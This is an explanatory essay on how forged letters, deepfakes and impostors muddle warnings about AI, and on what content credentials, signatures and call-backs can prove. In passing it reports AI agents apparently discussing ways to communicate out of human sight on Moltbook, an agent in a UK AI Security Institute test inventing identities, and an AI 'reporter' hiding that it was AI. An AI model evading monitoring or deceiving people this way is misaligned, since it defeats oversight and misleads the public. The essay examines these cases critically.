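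Hardly anyone could have believed that Xi's name was genuine, so it misled few readers. LeCun's name did more harm because he was the best-known sceptic of such warnings among leading researchers. A reader who saw it would have come away with a badly mistaken view of where the field stood.

The institute removed false names and stopped displaying new ones while it caught up with the checking. It told readers that it had verified the signatures near the top of the list directly. This was sensible, because most readers only cared about the first few dozen names. The letter eventually attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and checking them all at five minutes each would take one person at least 2,500 hours. But reporters had already begun covering the joke signatures, so Xi's fake one drew attention away from Bengio, Russell and the other researchers who had signed.

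Later organisers made it harder to add false names. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023 with about 350 names already attached, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of those three leaders disowned it. Organisers can check a short list gathered before publication much more easily than an open form, and they have a chance to catch false names before any reader sees them.

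Warnings are harder to verify when employees withhold their names because they fear for their jobs. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for protection for people who raise concerns. Six of them signed anonymously as current or former employees of OpenAI. Readers could look up the seven who gave their names, but had to trust that those seven had not invented the other six.

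### Videos of people who warn

A forger can add a person's name to a list, but can also fake a recording of that person speaking. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most associated with warnings about AI, have given hours of filmed interviews and lectures that provide ample material for a fake.

The most widely seen synthetic videos of a leading figure in AI were probably those of Altman. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in the autumn of 2025, he let other users put his likeness in their clips. One popular clip was fake security footage of him stealing graphics cards from a Target store. Few viewers can have thought the theft was real, but the clips got a large audience used to seeing realistic fake footage of Altman. If someone later leaks a real recording of an AI executive, that audience may be more likely to dismiss it as fake.

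A fake retraction from a scientist such as Hinton may do more harm than a fake warning. He has said alarming things in public many times, so one more would tell viewers little even if they believed it. A video in which he appeared to admit that he had exaggerated would be news, and it would suit anyone who wanted his real warnings forgotten. Hinton could deny it within hours, but some viewers would never see the denial. This scenario is hypothetical.

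### When people pose as machines

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. Within days, screenshots spread that seemed to show agents founding a religion, complaining about their owners and discussing ways to talk where no human could listen. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared one of the screenshots and marvelled at the site.

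Some of the alarming posts were the work of people. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into the three most viral screenshots about private communication. He traced two to accounts whose human owners were marketing messaging apps for AI agents. The third showed a post that didn't exist. Stewart deserves credit for checking, because his employer thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone and could have used the screenshots as publicity.

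The site had no way of verifying that an "agent" was a program, and a person could post by sending the same kind of request that an agent would. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate whether agents were posting on their own or had been prompted by their owners. The software that most agents ran on activates them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posts on a regular schedule, and an owner who steps in to prompt it disrupts that schedule. None of the viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. However, the method can miss an owner's influence if the owner tells an agent in advance to write about overthrowing humanity and then lets it post on schedule.

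Most impostors in earlier cases claimed another person's role, but on Moltbook people posed as software, and they fooled some experts. The immediate damage was slight. In the longer term, the episode may hurt whoever next publishes a real transcript of agents trying to avoid human monitoring, because readers who remember Moltbook will reasonably suspect a marketing stunt. Yet only six months later, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed the test in which an agent really had invented several identities. The institute could show its logs, but a lone employee with only a screenshot would have no such evidence.

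### What the accused can gain

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), Chesney and Citron described the *liar's dividend*, the advantage of being able to call true evidence fake. They argued that such denials sound more plausible as the public learns more about fabrications. Campaigns to teach the public about deepfakes therefore increase the dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, which the American Political Science Review published online in 2024. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults either read about a politician's real scandal or watched a video of it. They then saw either no response from the politician or one written by the researchers, and said how much they supported the politician. In some responses, the politician claimed that the story was fake and that nobody can know what to believe any more. In others, the politician tried to rally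 supporters by blaming opponents for the fake, or apologized.

When a politician falsely called a written report fake, both versions of the claim raised support, within the politician's own party and among others. They also helped the politician more than apologising or staying silent. The same claims about video had little or no effect. Participants' trust in the media in general didn't fall, though many people had feared it would.

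The difference between text and video is the most useful part of the result, but also the part most likely to be out of date. Viewers presumably trusted their own eyes over a politician's denial. But in the 2026 experiment described earlier, viewers identified barely half of the clips from new video generators as fake. People who have learned from experience how often fake video fools them may start to accept denials of video as well.

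The experiments were about politicians, so applying the finding to a company accused of hiding a dangerous model is an inference. It seems reasonable in the main respect, because nearly all warnings from inside AI companies reach the public as text, often from unnamed sources, as in the Axios story about unreleased models. In the experiments, false denials weakened that kind of evidence. A company could also point to the food-delivery hoax, in which the denials were true.

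Other differences suggest that a false denial would help an AI company less than it helps a politician. Voters often want to believe a politician from their party, whereas few people feel such loyalty to an AI company, though its investors and some of its customers may. The company's employees also know whether a memo is real, and one of them might contradict the denial. And a company has more to lose from a lie. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

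The law affects how much a denial should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks a leaked memo is 80% likely to be genuine, and the company always denies forged memos. If it would also always deny genuine ones, its denial isn't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 80%. If fear of penalties means it would deny only one genuine memo in ten, a denial should lower the odds that the memo is genuine from 4:1 to 0.4:1, or about 29%. Penalties therefore help a company that is the victim of a forgery by making honest denials more believable, but they also make the occasional false denial more believable.

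Tesla has already cited deepfakes in court to cast doubt on recordings of Elon Musk. After Walter Huang died in 2018 in a Tesla that was using the company's Autopilot driving software, his family sued and wanted to question Musk about recorded statements on the software's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, as a famous man, he was the subject of many deepfakes. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any celebrity disown anything they had said in public. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath, Reuters reported.

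Readers of a leaked memo and most reporters can't compel an answer, as the judge could with Musk. The liar's dividend, the benefit of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake, is therefore probably largest in the days after a story breaks, before a regulator or court can demand the records. It may never shrink if neither demands them.

### Is more doubt a good thing?

One could argue that Moltbook and the food-delivery hoax did some good if they made the public more sceptical, because people believe too much of what they read.

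Whether that's right depends on what kind of wariness people learn. Imagine readers who believe 70% of true reports and 40% of false ones. After a warning about fakes, they might believe 65% and 15%, which would mean they had become better at telling the two apart. Or they might believe 50% and 20%. Belief in both would then have fallen by 20 points, leaving the gap between them at 30 points. Researchers call this gap *discernment*. If a study measures only belief in false reports, both results will look like successes.

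General warnings about deepfakes seem to make people distrust real recordings. In two survey experiments, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning didn't make them better at spotting manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to dismiss real ones. Similarly, players of the online listening game described earlier caught about as many fake voices as players had in 2021 but trusted fewer real ones.

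Training can work better than a bare warning. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave people a short set of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The gap in perceived accuracy between mainstream and false headlines grew by 26.5% in a US sample and by 17.5% among educated Indians.

But even useful advice can make people doubt true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of games that teach players the tricks of fake news, and found that players had mostly become more likely to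 call any headline false.

People may need little encouragement to doubt real warnings. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people could tell true news from false quite well, but they were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

How much this matters depends on how common fakes are, which many of these experiments don't reproduce because they show people about as many false items as true ones. Suppose a warning lowers belief in false reports by 20 percentage points and in true ones by 5. If half of 100 reports are false, readers avoid ten false beliefs and lose two or three true ones. If only ten are false, they avoid two and lose four or five. With these figures, the warning does more good than harm only when more than a fifth of the reports are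 false, assuming both mistakes are equally harmful. That assumption may not hold for warnings about dangerous AI, because someone who believes a false report of an escaped model usually wastes some time and worry, while an official who dismisses a true one could miss the chance to act.

Unlike the people in these surveys, officials and reporters don't have to judge on the spot. Doubt does less harm when it leads them to check a warning by phone than when it leads them to discard it, though checking still takes time, as curl's maintainers found.

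A warning about impersonation does the least damage to real sources when it names a particular fake. The Intercept told readers to stop using one Signal username and gave them another. Readers could then reject the impostor without losing any trust in The Intercept or other tip lines.

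## What can content provenance prove?

*Content provenance* is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was changed. It lets an honest publisher supply evidence in advance, instead of leaving viewers to search for flaws. Detection tools, which look for signs of forgery, couldn't prove that the real photograph from Mitch McConnell's office was genuine, because a good forgery may show no such signs.

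The main open standard for such records is *C2PA*, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains it. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the technology in 2021. Users see it as Content Credentials.

### One video, step by step

Suppose an AI company publishes a two-minute video in which its head of safety explains how a model escaped from a test. C2PA describes roughly the following process:

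1. The company's editing software computes a *hash* of the finished video, a short code calculated from all of its content. Changing a single pixel changes the code, and it's practically impossible to make a different video with the same one.
2. The software writes a *manifest*, a list of statements about the file, such as when someone recorded it, which tools they edited it with and whether AI generated any of it. The manifest also contains the hash.
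3. The software signs the manifest with a secret key, so that anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. It usually stores the signed manifest inside the video file.
4. A viewer opens the video in a program that supports the standard. The program checks the signature and the signer's *certificate*, a digital document in which an issuing authority vouches for the holder of the key. It also checks the certificate against a list of trusted ones.
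5. The program computes the video's hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the two match, nobody has changed the video since the company signed it.

Suppose a broadcaster then cuts the statement to 20 seconds. If the broadcaster's software supports the standard, it adds a second manifest that lists the cut and has its own hash and signature. The company's manifest stays in the file, but viewers can no longer test it without the full video to hash. They have only a record that the broadcaster's software found the original valid when an editor imported it. The credential would still be valid even if the broadcaster had cut the sentence in which the head of safety admitted to a month's delay.

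If someone shortens a signed clip with software that doesn't support C2PA, the clip no longer matches the company's hash, and the viewer's program reports the mismatch. But someone can then open the shortened clip in a program that does support C2PA and sign it again. C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the earlier cut, even though no manifest records that cut.

### What a valid credential leaves open

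A valid credential shows which key signed the manifest and that the file hasn't changed since. C2PA says provenance information alone can't establish whether content is true, so a credential can't confirm by itself that the head of safety told the truth or that the escape happened as described.

A content credential may not show who published a video. The signing key usually belongs to a camera or a program, and the core standard doesn't cover the identity of people or organisations. An impostor could use a camera that supports the standard to film an actor in front of a company's logo, and the video would get a valid credential. The credential would show the make of camera, but a hurried viewer might see the badge and assume that the company had made the video.

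Publishers who want their names in the record can use an extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's (CAWG) *Identity Assertion*, which ties a named person or organisation to a file in a way they can't later deny. According to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers and their certificates. That list is for news publishers, but an AI company or a regulator could post its certificate on its own website for viewers to compare with the one in a file.

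Whether the manifest is accurate depends on the machine that made it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, explains that the owner of an ordinary computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes manifests, and so could get it to sign a statement that a camera had recorded an AI-generated scene. Phones are harder to tamper with in this way, and well-run data centres are harder still. The report concludes that conventional cameras and recorders working offline can't give high confidence unless their makers build in secure hardware. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so it had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

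In January, C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of the standard, which introduced certificates that can reflect how secure the signing device is. C2PA hadn't yet decided how to present this to the public when Young and colleagues wrote.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A manifest travels with a file, so it's easy to lose. A screenshot of the company's video, for example, won't have one. Two other methods last longer but prove less.

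An invisible *watermark* is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture or sound that software can detect but people don't notice. It often carries little more than a reference number. Such a watermark exposed the fake Uber badge in the food-delivery hoax. The software uses a statistical test, so it sometimes misses a watermark or reports one that isn't there.

*Fingerprint* matching leaves the file unchanged. Software computes a rough summary of the picture or sound, called a fingerprint, and searches for it in a database of fingerprints of known files. Unlike a hash, which changes with any edit, a fingerprint should stay the same after small edits. But two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so a person needs to check important matches.

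The table is based on the comparison by Young and colleagues.

| Method | After a screenshot or upload | After compression or a small edit | Against a skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Often lost | Hash no longer matches, unless the software signs again | Easy to remove; hard to forge without a trusted key |
| Invisible watermark | Usually survives | Usually survives | Attackers can remove it, and sometimes forge it |
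| Fingerprint | Often still matches, if the original is in the database | Usually still matches | Attackers can avoid a match or cause a false one |

The methods work better together. If someone strips the manifest from a file, a number in the watermark can lead to a stored copy. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get for a file protected in all three ways. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of those, either the file had a valid manifest or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

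Both situations require an exact match. If a social network compresses the company's video, the watermark may still lead a viewer to the company's manifest, but the hash won't match, so the viewer can't tell whether the video was only compressed or someone changed a sentence in it. Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider leaving out such results, because people may trust the results too much. They also recommend that forensic investigators be able to see them.

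Someone can also use the system to discredit genuine footage. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which a person uses an AI editor to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The editor accurately records that AI modified the picture, but a crude checking tool labels the whole picture as AI. A company wanting to dismiss a leaked photograph could point to that label. A better tool would show viewers the original and mark the altered area, so they could see that the change was trivial.

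### Nikon withdraws its certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update for its Z6III camera that included the "Nikon Authenticity Service", which gave photographs C2PA credentials (Nikon, 2025). Eight days later, it confirmed a technical problem. The photographer Adam Horshack had found a security flaw and falsified images that passed as authentic.

Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke the certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that all certificates issued between the launch and the suspension became invalid. Nikon told users that the credentials on their pictures no longer proved provenance, so honest photographers lost their evidence along with the forgers.

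heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking websites still accepted Horshack's falsified images. Revoking a certificate only helps if the checking program receives the revocation, and Nikon doesn't control all of these programs. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) made the same point in its headline. An investigator who checked a picture that September could have got different answers from different websites.

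Horshack got a real Nikon camera to sign images it shouldn't have, so the signatures could be valid even though the pictures were false. This kind of error is harder for viewers to notice than a broken signature. Nikon's failure doesn't show that the standard's mathematics is weak.

### What social networks do with the data

Most people would see the company's video on a social network, which might remove its credential. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a credential and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, with a note about "altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to read.

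Four of the platforms belong to companies on the coalition's steering committee: Google (YouTube), Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft (LinkedIn). The Washington Post tested only an AI-generated video, but platforms that strip the manifest from such a video would presumably strip it from a genuine statement too.

Later results were better, though still uneven. In its first audit, the news site Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 and found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 15 of 105 images (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*).

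One problem is that platforms read different kinds of provenance data. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* notes that Pinterest recognised the C2PA data in OpenAI's images but not in Google's. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed because Meta had recorded their origin in a different format.

A picture without an AI label is therefore not much more likely to be real. Suppose half of the pictures a user sees are AI-generated, and platforms never label real ones by mistake. At Instagram's labelling rate, an unlabelled picture would have about a 54% chance of being real, up from 50%. At LinkedIn's rate, the chance would be about 75%.

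Users also lose credentials by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that Sora's download button kept the credential, but right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one.

### What a missing credential means

C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. Credentials are optional, and the coalition says it doesn't want everyone to trust unsigned media less. Young and colleagues expect that checks of most files will find no credentials until the standard is more common. WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence, expects that much online content will never have traceable provenance.

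A missing credential is stronger evidence that a file is fake when more genuine files have one. Suppose a viewer thinks a video is as likely to be real as fake, and no fake has a valid credential. If 5% of real videos have one, its absence lowers the chance that the video is real from 50% to 49%. If the supposed publisher attaches valid credentials to 95% of its videos, the chance falls to about 5%.

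An AI company, a regulator or an evaluator could sign every official video and announce that it does so, which would make a missing credential a reason for suspicion. This would only work if viewers got the video from a place that keeps the credential, such as the publisher's own website, because a platform that strips credentials from every file also removes them from genuine videos. Ordinary employees make no such promise to sign their footage, so a newsroom shouldn't reject what they send just because it lacks a credential.

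### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, as does California's AI Transparency Act (summarized by Young and colleagues).

| In force from | Law | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | Mark output in a form that software can detect |
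| 2 August 2026 | EU, Article 50(4) | Those who use the AI, called deployers | Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest |
| August 2026 | California | Providers of generative AI | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible one, and give the public a detection tool |
| January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect and keep provenance data where feasible, and show it to users |
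| January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer users the option of adding provenance data |

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to the European duties, on 10 June 2026. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, and the Commission issued final guidelines on Article 50. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), signing the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance but may reduce a fine, and providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection tools work together.

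Under the guidelines, a realistic portrait of an invented person can count as a deepfake, so a made-up face for a supposed AI company employee might need a label. AI agents must also disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. "Michael Chen", the apparent AI reporter for Acutus, disclosed neither in its emails, although they went to Americans and predated the rules.

Other parts of the guidelines leave gaps that impostors can exploit. Providers don't have to mark AI translations or short outputs, and the fraudsters and suspected intelligence operatives whom OpenAI banned used ChatGPT heavily for translation. Deployers have to label deepfakes themselves, which someone planning a deception won't do. Fakes from freely available models may carry no marks, since users can run those models without marking the output.

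California's law requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues think it isn't feasible, because novices can remove visible marks and sophisticated attackers can remove invisible ones. They also worry that the platform rules may lead platforms to display unsigned data that anyone can edit, such as the date a camera adds to a photograph. A platform could then present an old picture of an evacuated data centre as today's news.

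The 2027 duty could still help genuine publishers more than any of the rules on marking AI content, because it requires large platforms to stop stripping signed provenance where they can. But neither law requires companies to sign their genuine statements, and even the 2028 rule for cameras only requires them to offer the option.

### When the record names the source

An AI company wants viewers to know that it made its video, but an employee who secretly films a meeting usually wants to stay anonymous. Provenance data could identify that employee because it can include a name, a time, a place and a device.

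The core version of the C2PA standard doesn't require the creator's name, and the identity extension is optional. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists anonymous and pseudonymous signing among the protections, along with redaction, which removes statements from a manifest. The new manifest records the redaction, so viewers know something is missing. C2PA gives the example of a witness who films police violence and sends the footage to a human rights organisation. The organisation checks the footage, redacts the witness's details and passes the footage on with a valid credential. The witness has to trust the organisation, much as a source has to trust a reporter.

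WITNESS supports provenance but doubts that these options will protect people in practice. Its July 2026 report presents seven invented scenarios. In one, quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, a documentary maker gives her name when she installs editing software. By default, the software adds her name to every file she exports, and the setting that stops it is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

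The standard allows this scenario, because the extension is optional for the software's makers and they switched it on. An engineer exporting a recording on a company laptop could make the same mistake, and might know less about how the company had set up its software.

Removing the name may not be enough to keep a source anonymous. In another scenario, a human rights organisation hides its identity on footage from a war zone but signs its other work openly with the same unusual software. An investigator can match the two and narrow the possible sources to people in that region who use that software. A safety researcher who posts signed videos under their own name and leaks one anonymously could be exposed in the same way, if few colleagues use the same tools.

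Redacted details can also be recovered. C2PA warns that a watermark or fingerprint may lead to an earlier manifest, stored online, that still contains what someone removed from the file. The same feature lets a publisher recover a stripped credential, so strengthening the link between file and record also increases the risk to the source.

Depending on how it works, a tool that checks a file's provenance may contact an outside server, which records who looked up which file and when. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists such tracking as a possible harm. If a leaked video came from an AI company's own system and the tool looked it up on the company's server, the company could learn that a reporter had the video before the reporter asked for comment. A tool that works offline avoids this, but may not detect revoked certificates.

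Signing certificates can also expose whistleblowers. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a whistleblower who records incriminating conversations and signs the audio with a company-issued identity. The signature would be good evidence that the recording came from an insider, but the company could recognise its own certificate and identify the employee. Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for every file, which stops viewers from linking two files to one person. Paquin warns that the issuer can still recognise each certificate. Paquin, a cryptographer at Microsoft, has built prototypes that hide the signer from the issuer too, but existing verification software can't read the results.

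For now, a source who fears exposure is usually safer sending a recording without a credential, though the reporter then has to confirm it by other means. If the source does hand over a signed original, the newsroom can check it on a machine that doesn't contact outside servers, then publish a fresh copy under its own name. Viewers would know that the newsroom stands behind the footage, but they would have to trust the newsroom about the source.

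### Which channels it suits

Provenance works best when the sender wants to be identified and can sign the file before anyone else handles it. An AI company's video about an incident, a regulator's recorded announcement and a newsroom's published footage all meet both conditions. If a scientist such as Geoffrey Hinton signed every video he released, a forged retraction would lack his usual credential. Anyone who checked would have good reason to doubt the video, though many viewers wouldn't check.

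Content provenance offers much less to someone answering a call. The OpenAI employees who spoke to two comedians posing as a Ukrainian official had no finished file to check while they were talking. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard extends credentials to live video, but C2PA describes this as a feature for broadcasts and streams, not private calls.

Version 2.3 also covers plain text documents, and Office files and PDFs could already carry a manifest. But an internal memo is unlikely to have one unless the company signs its internal documents, and if a source photographs or retypes the memo, the copy won't include the manifest. Text watermarks are weak because paraphrasing can remove them and they are hard to detect in short passages. An official who receives an email from a supposed evaluator therefore has to check the sender, because the text carries almost no evidence of where it came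 from.

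## What can signed messages and call-backs prove?

Anyone can write an email that claims to come from METR, the AI evaluator. METR could make its genuine emails harder to imitate by adding a *digital signature*, a code made with a secret key that anyone can check with the matching public key. Content Credentials use the same method for files. For an email, it works like this:

1. METR's software creates a pair of keys. METR keeps one secret and publishes the other.
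2. When METR writes an email, the software computes its hash, as it would for a signed video.
3. The software combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature, and sends it with the email.
4. The recipient's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits it.

RSA, a scheme from the 1970s, does this with multiplication and remainders. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash of the email is 4. The sender multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient multiplies three 16s together to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone had changed the email so that its hash was 5, the remainder wouldn't match it. A forger could easily work out the secret 7 here, because 33 is 3 ×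 11. In real use, the number in place of 33 has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to find its factors.

A digital signature assures the recipient that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has changed it since, according to *Digital Signatures*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) note in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that the recipient can also use the signature to convince someone else. For example, a regulator could show a court a signed email from METR, and METR couldn't easily deny having sent it.

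A signature shows only that someone used the secret key. A thief who copied METR's key could sign as METR, and METR could disown an embarrassing email by claiming that a thief had signed it. METR can revoke a stolen key, but readers then need to know which emails were signed before the theft. Adobe's *About digital signature technology* describes a partial remedy: a separate service timestamps the signature, which shows that it existed before the owner's certificate was revoked.

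### Whose key is it?

An impostor can create a pair of signing keys in seconds and label it "METR". If the public key arrives in the same email as the signature, checking the signature shows only that it was made with the matching private key. The recipient still has to find out independently who owns the key, which is usually harder than checking the signature.

One way to check who signed a message is to rely on a certificate, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, compares to a driving licence. The recipient then has to trust the authority that issued the certificate, and that trust can be misplaced. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google's websites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran.

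Users of OpenPGP, a system for signing and encrypting email, can instead vouch for each other's keys. This "web of trust" works well among people who have met. Among strangers, invented people can vouch for other invented people, a weakness that Douceur proved for computer networks.

A newsroom or regulator can also publish its key on its own website, and the key is then as trustworthy as the website. The impostor who took over The Intercept's Signal username received messages meant for the newsroom. Taking over the newsroom's name on a key directory wouldn't have given the impostor its secret key, though sources would have been safer only if they had checked the key.

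Keys are also useful between people who have never proved their identities. If a stranger signs ten messages with the same key, a reporter knows that whoever holds the key sent all ten. That doesn't show where the stranger works, but it stops somebody else from joining the conversation in the stranger's name.

### Email

A person's mail provider probably checks incoming emails for a signature, though most people never look for one themselves. The owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @, can use *SPF* to publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail. The recipient's server checks whether a message came from one of them. With *DKIM*, the sending server signs the message, and the recipient's server looks up the public key in the domain's public records. *DMARC* checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's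 owner ask other servers to reject messages that fail.

These checks help only if organisations turn them on fully. In May 2024 the FBI, the State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that North Korean hackers were posing as journalists and academics by exploiting domains with weak DMARC settings. Some domain owners had published no policy, and others had asked recipients to take no action against emails that failed the checks.

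A strict policy still doesn't stop an impostor from using a lookalike domain. Someone who registers METR's name with one letter changed owns the new domain and can pass every check for it. The hackers who posed as Representative Moolenaar wrote from a non-government address, so recipients had to notice that the address was wrong. Acutus also owned its domain and could have signed every email correctly, even though its reporter didn't exist.

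The checks also can't detect an intruder in a genuine mailbox, because the organisation's server will sign the intruder's emails like any others. Similarly, posts from the hijacked X accounts of OpenAI staff came from the real accounts, but the staff hadn't written them.

DKIM can also help authenticate leaked emails, though it was not designed for that. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and some people suggested they might be forged. Outsiders found valid DKIM signatures on many of them, which showed that nobody had altered those emails after the servers signed them. A reporter could check a leaked email from an AI company in the same way, without contacting the company.

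Handing over the email could expose the source, though. The reporter needs the original message with its technical headers, and the signature usually covers the "To" line. If the email went to one person, the source can't delete that name without breaking the signature. An email to a list of 300 staff is safer to hand over, provided the source removes the unsigned headers that record its delivery. Some companies don't sign mail that stays inside their own systems, so an internal memo may have no signature to check.

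The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in 2020 that Google should regularly publish its old DKIM secret keys. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a valid signature would no longer prove that a stolen email was real. This would protect victims of email theft, but reporters would also lose good evidence that a leak is genuine.

A DKIM signature belongs to the domain and doesn't show which employee wrote the email. OpenPGP and S/MIME, a similar system based on certificates, let individuals sign with their own keys. Few people use either, perhaps because they are awkward. When Whitten and Tygar tested an early version of PGP in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), only a third of their 12 participants correctly signed and encrypted an email within 90 minutes. Modern programs are easier to use, but an engineer writing to a regulator for the first time is unlikely to have a key that the regulator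 knows.

### Phone calls

Callers can falsify the number that appears on the recipient's screen. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu and colleagues made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university and found that a falsified number significantly increased the share who gave away part of their Social Security number.

US phone companies now use STIR/SHAKEN to counter caller ID spoofing. The caller's phone company signs a statement about the call, and the recipient's company checks it. At the highest level, the caller's company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At lower levels, it vouches only for the customer, or only for where the call entered its network. Older equipment can lose the signature, and many calls from abroad never have one.

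Even a perfect system for authenticating calls would confirm only the number, not who is speaking. It wouldn't have exposed the person who posed as Susie Wiles, because the calls didn't come from her number. Nor would it have exposed the person who posed as Marco Rubio on Signal, where users choose their own display names.

### Signal

Signal encrypts messages so that only the two people talking can read them. For each pair of users, it computes a 60-digit *safety number* from both people's keys. If both phones show the same number, nobody is secretly intercepting the messages and passing them along.

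The number doesn't show who either person is. A researcher who compares numbers with someone posing as a ProPublica reporter will find a match, because the researcher is connected to the impostor's phone. The comparison is useful only if the two make it in person or over another channel where they already recognise each other. The number also changes when someone reinstalls the app, so most changes are innocent and users learn to ignore them.

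People rarely make the comparison unless someone tells them why it matters. In *Is That You, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour and colleagues studied 36 pairs of people using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger, which have similar checks. When the researchers only warned people about possible threats, 14% of attempts to find and complete the check succeeded. When they also explained its importance, 79% succeeded, though people took a long time. A newsroom could send new sources a short explanation, but an impostor could send the same one.

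The table compares these tools with a call-back, which means checking a contact by replying through an address or number obtained independently.

| Tool | What a pass shows | Who can check at the time | Can a third party check later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | An authorised server sent the email | Recipient's mail server | No, except by trusting that server's records |
| DKIM | The domain's server signed this email | Anyone with the original message | Yes, if someone kept the old public key |
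| DMARC | The visible domain matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | Recipient's mail server | Only through DKIM |
| OpenPGP or S/MIME | The holder of a personal key signed | Anyone who has the public key | Yes |
| STIR/SHAKEN | A phone company vouches for the number | Recipient's phone company | Not usually |
| Signal safety number | Nobody is intercepting the chat | The two users | No |
| Call-back | The person or office reached confirms the message | Whoever calls back | No, except by trusting the caller's account |

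### Why some messages are deniable

Signal's designers deliberately made it hard for a third party to verify who wrote a message in a private chat. The two phones share a secret key and use it to compute a code for each message. The recipient can tell that the other person wrote a message, because only the two phones have the key and the recipient didn't write it. A third party can't tell which of the two wrote it, because the recipient could have invented the message and computed its code. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer proposed this kind of system in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (2004), so that a private conversation online would leave no more proof than one in person.

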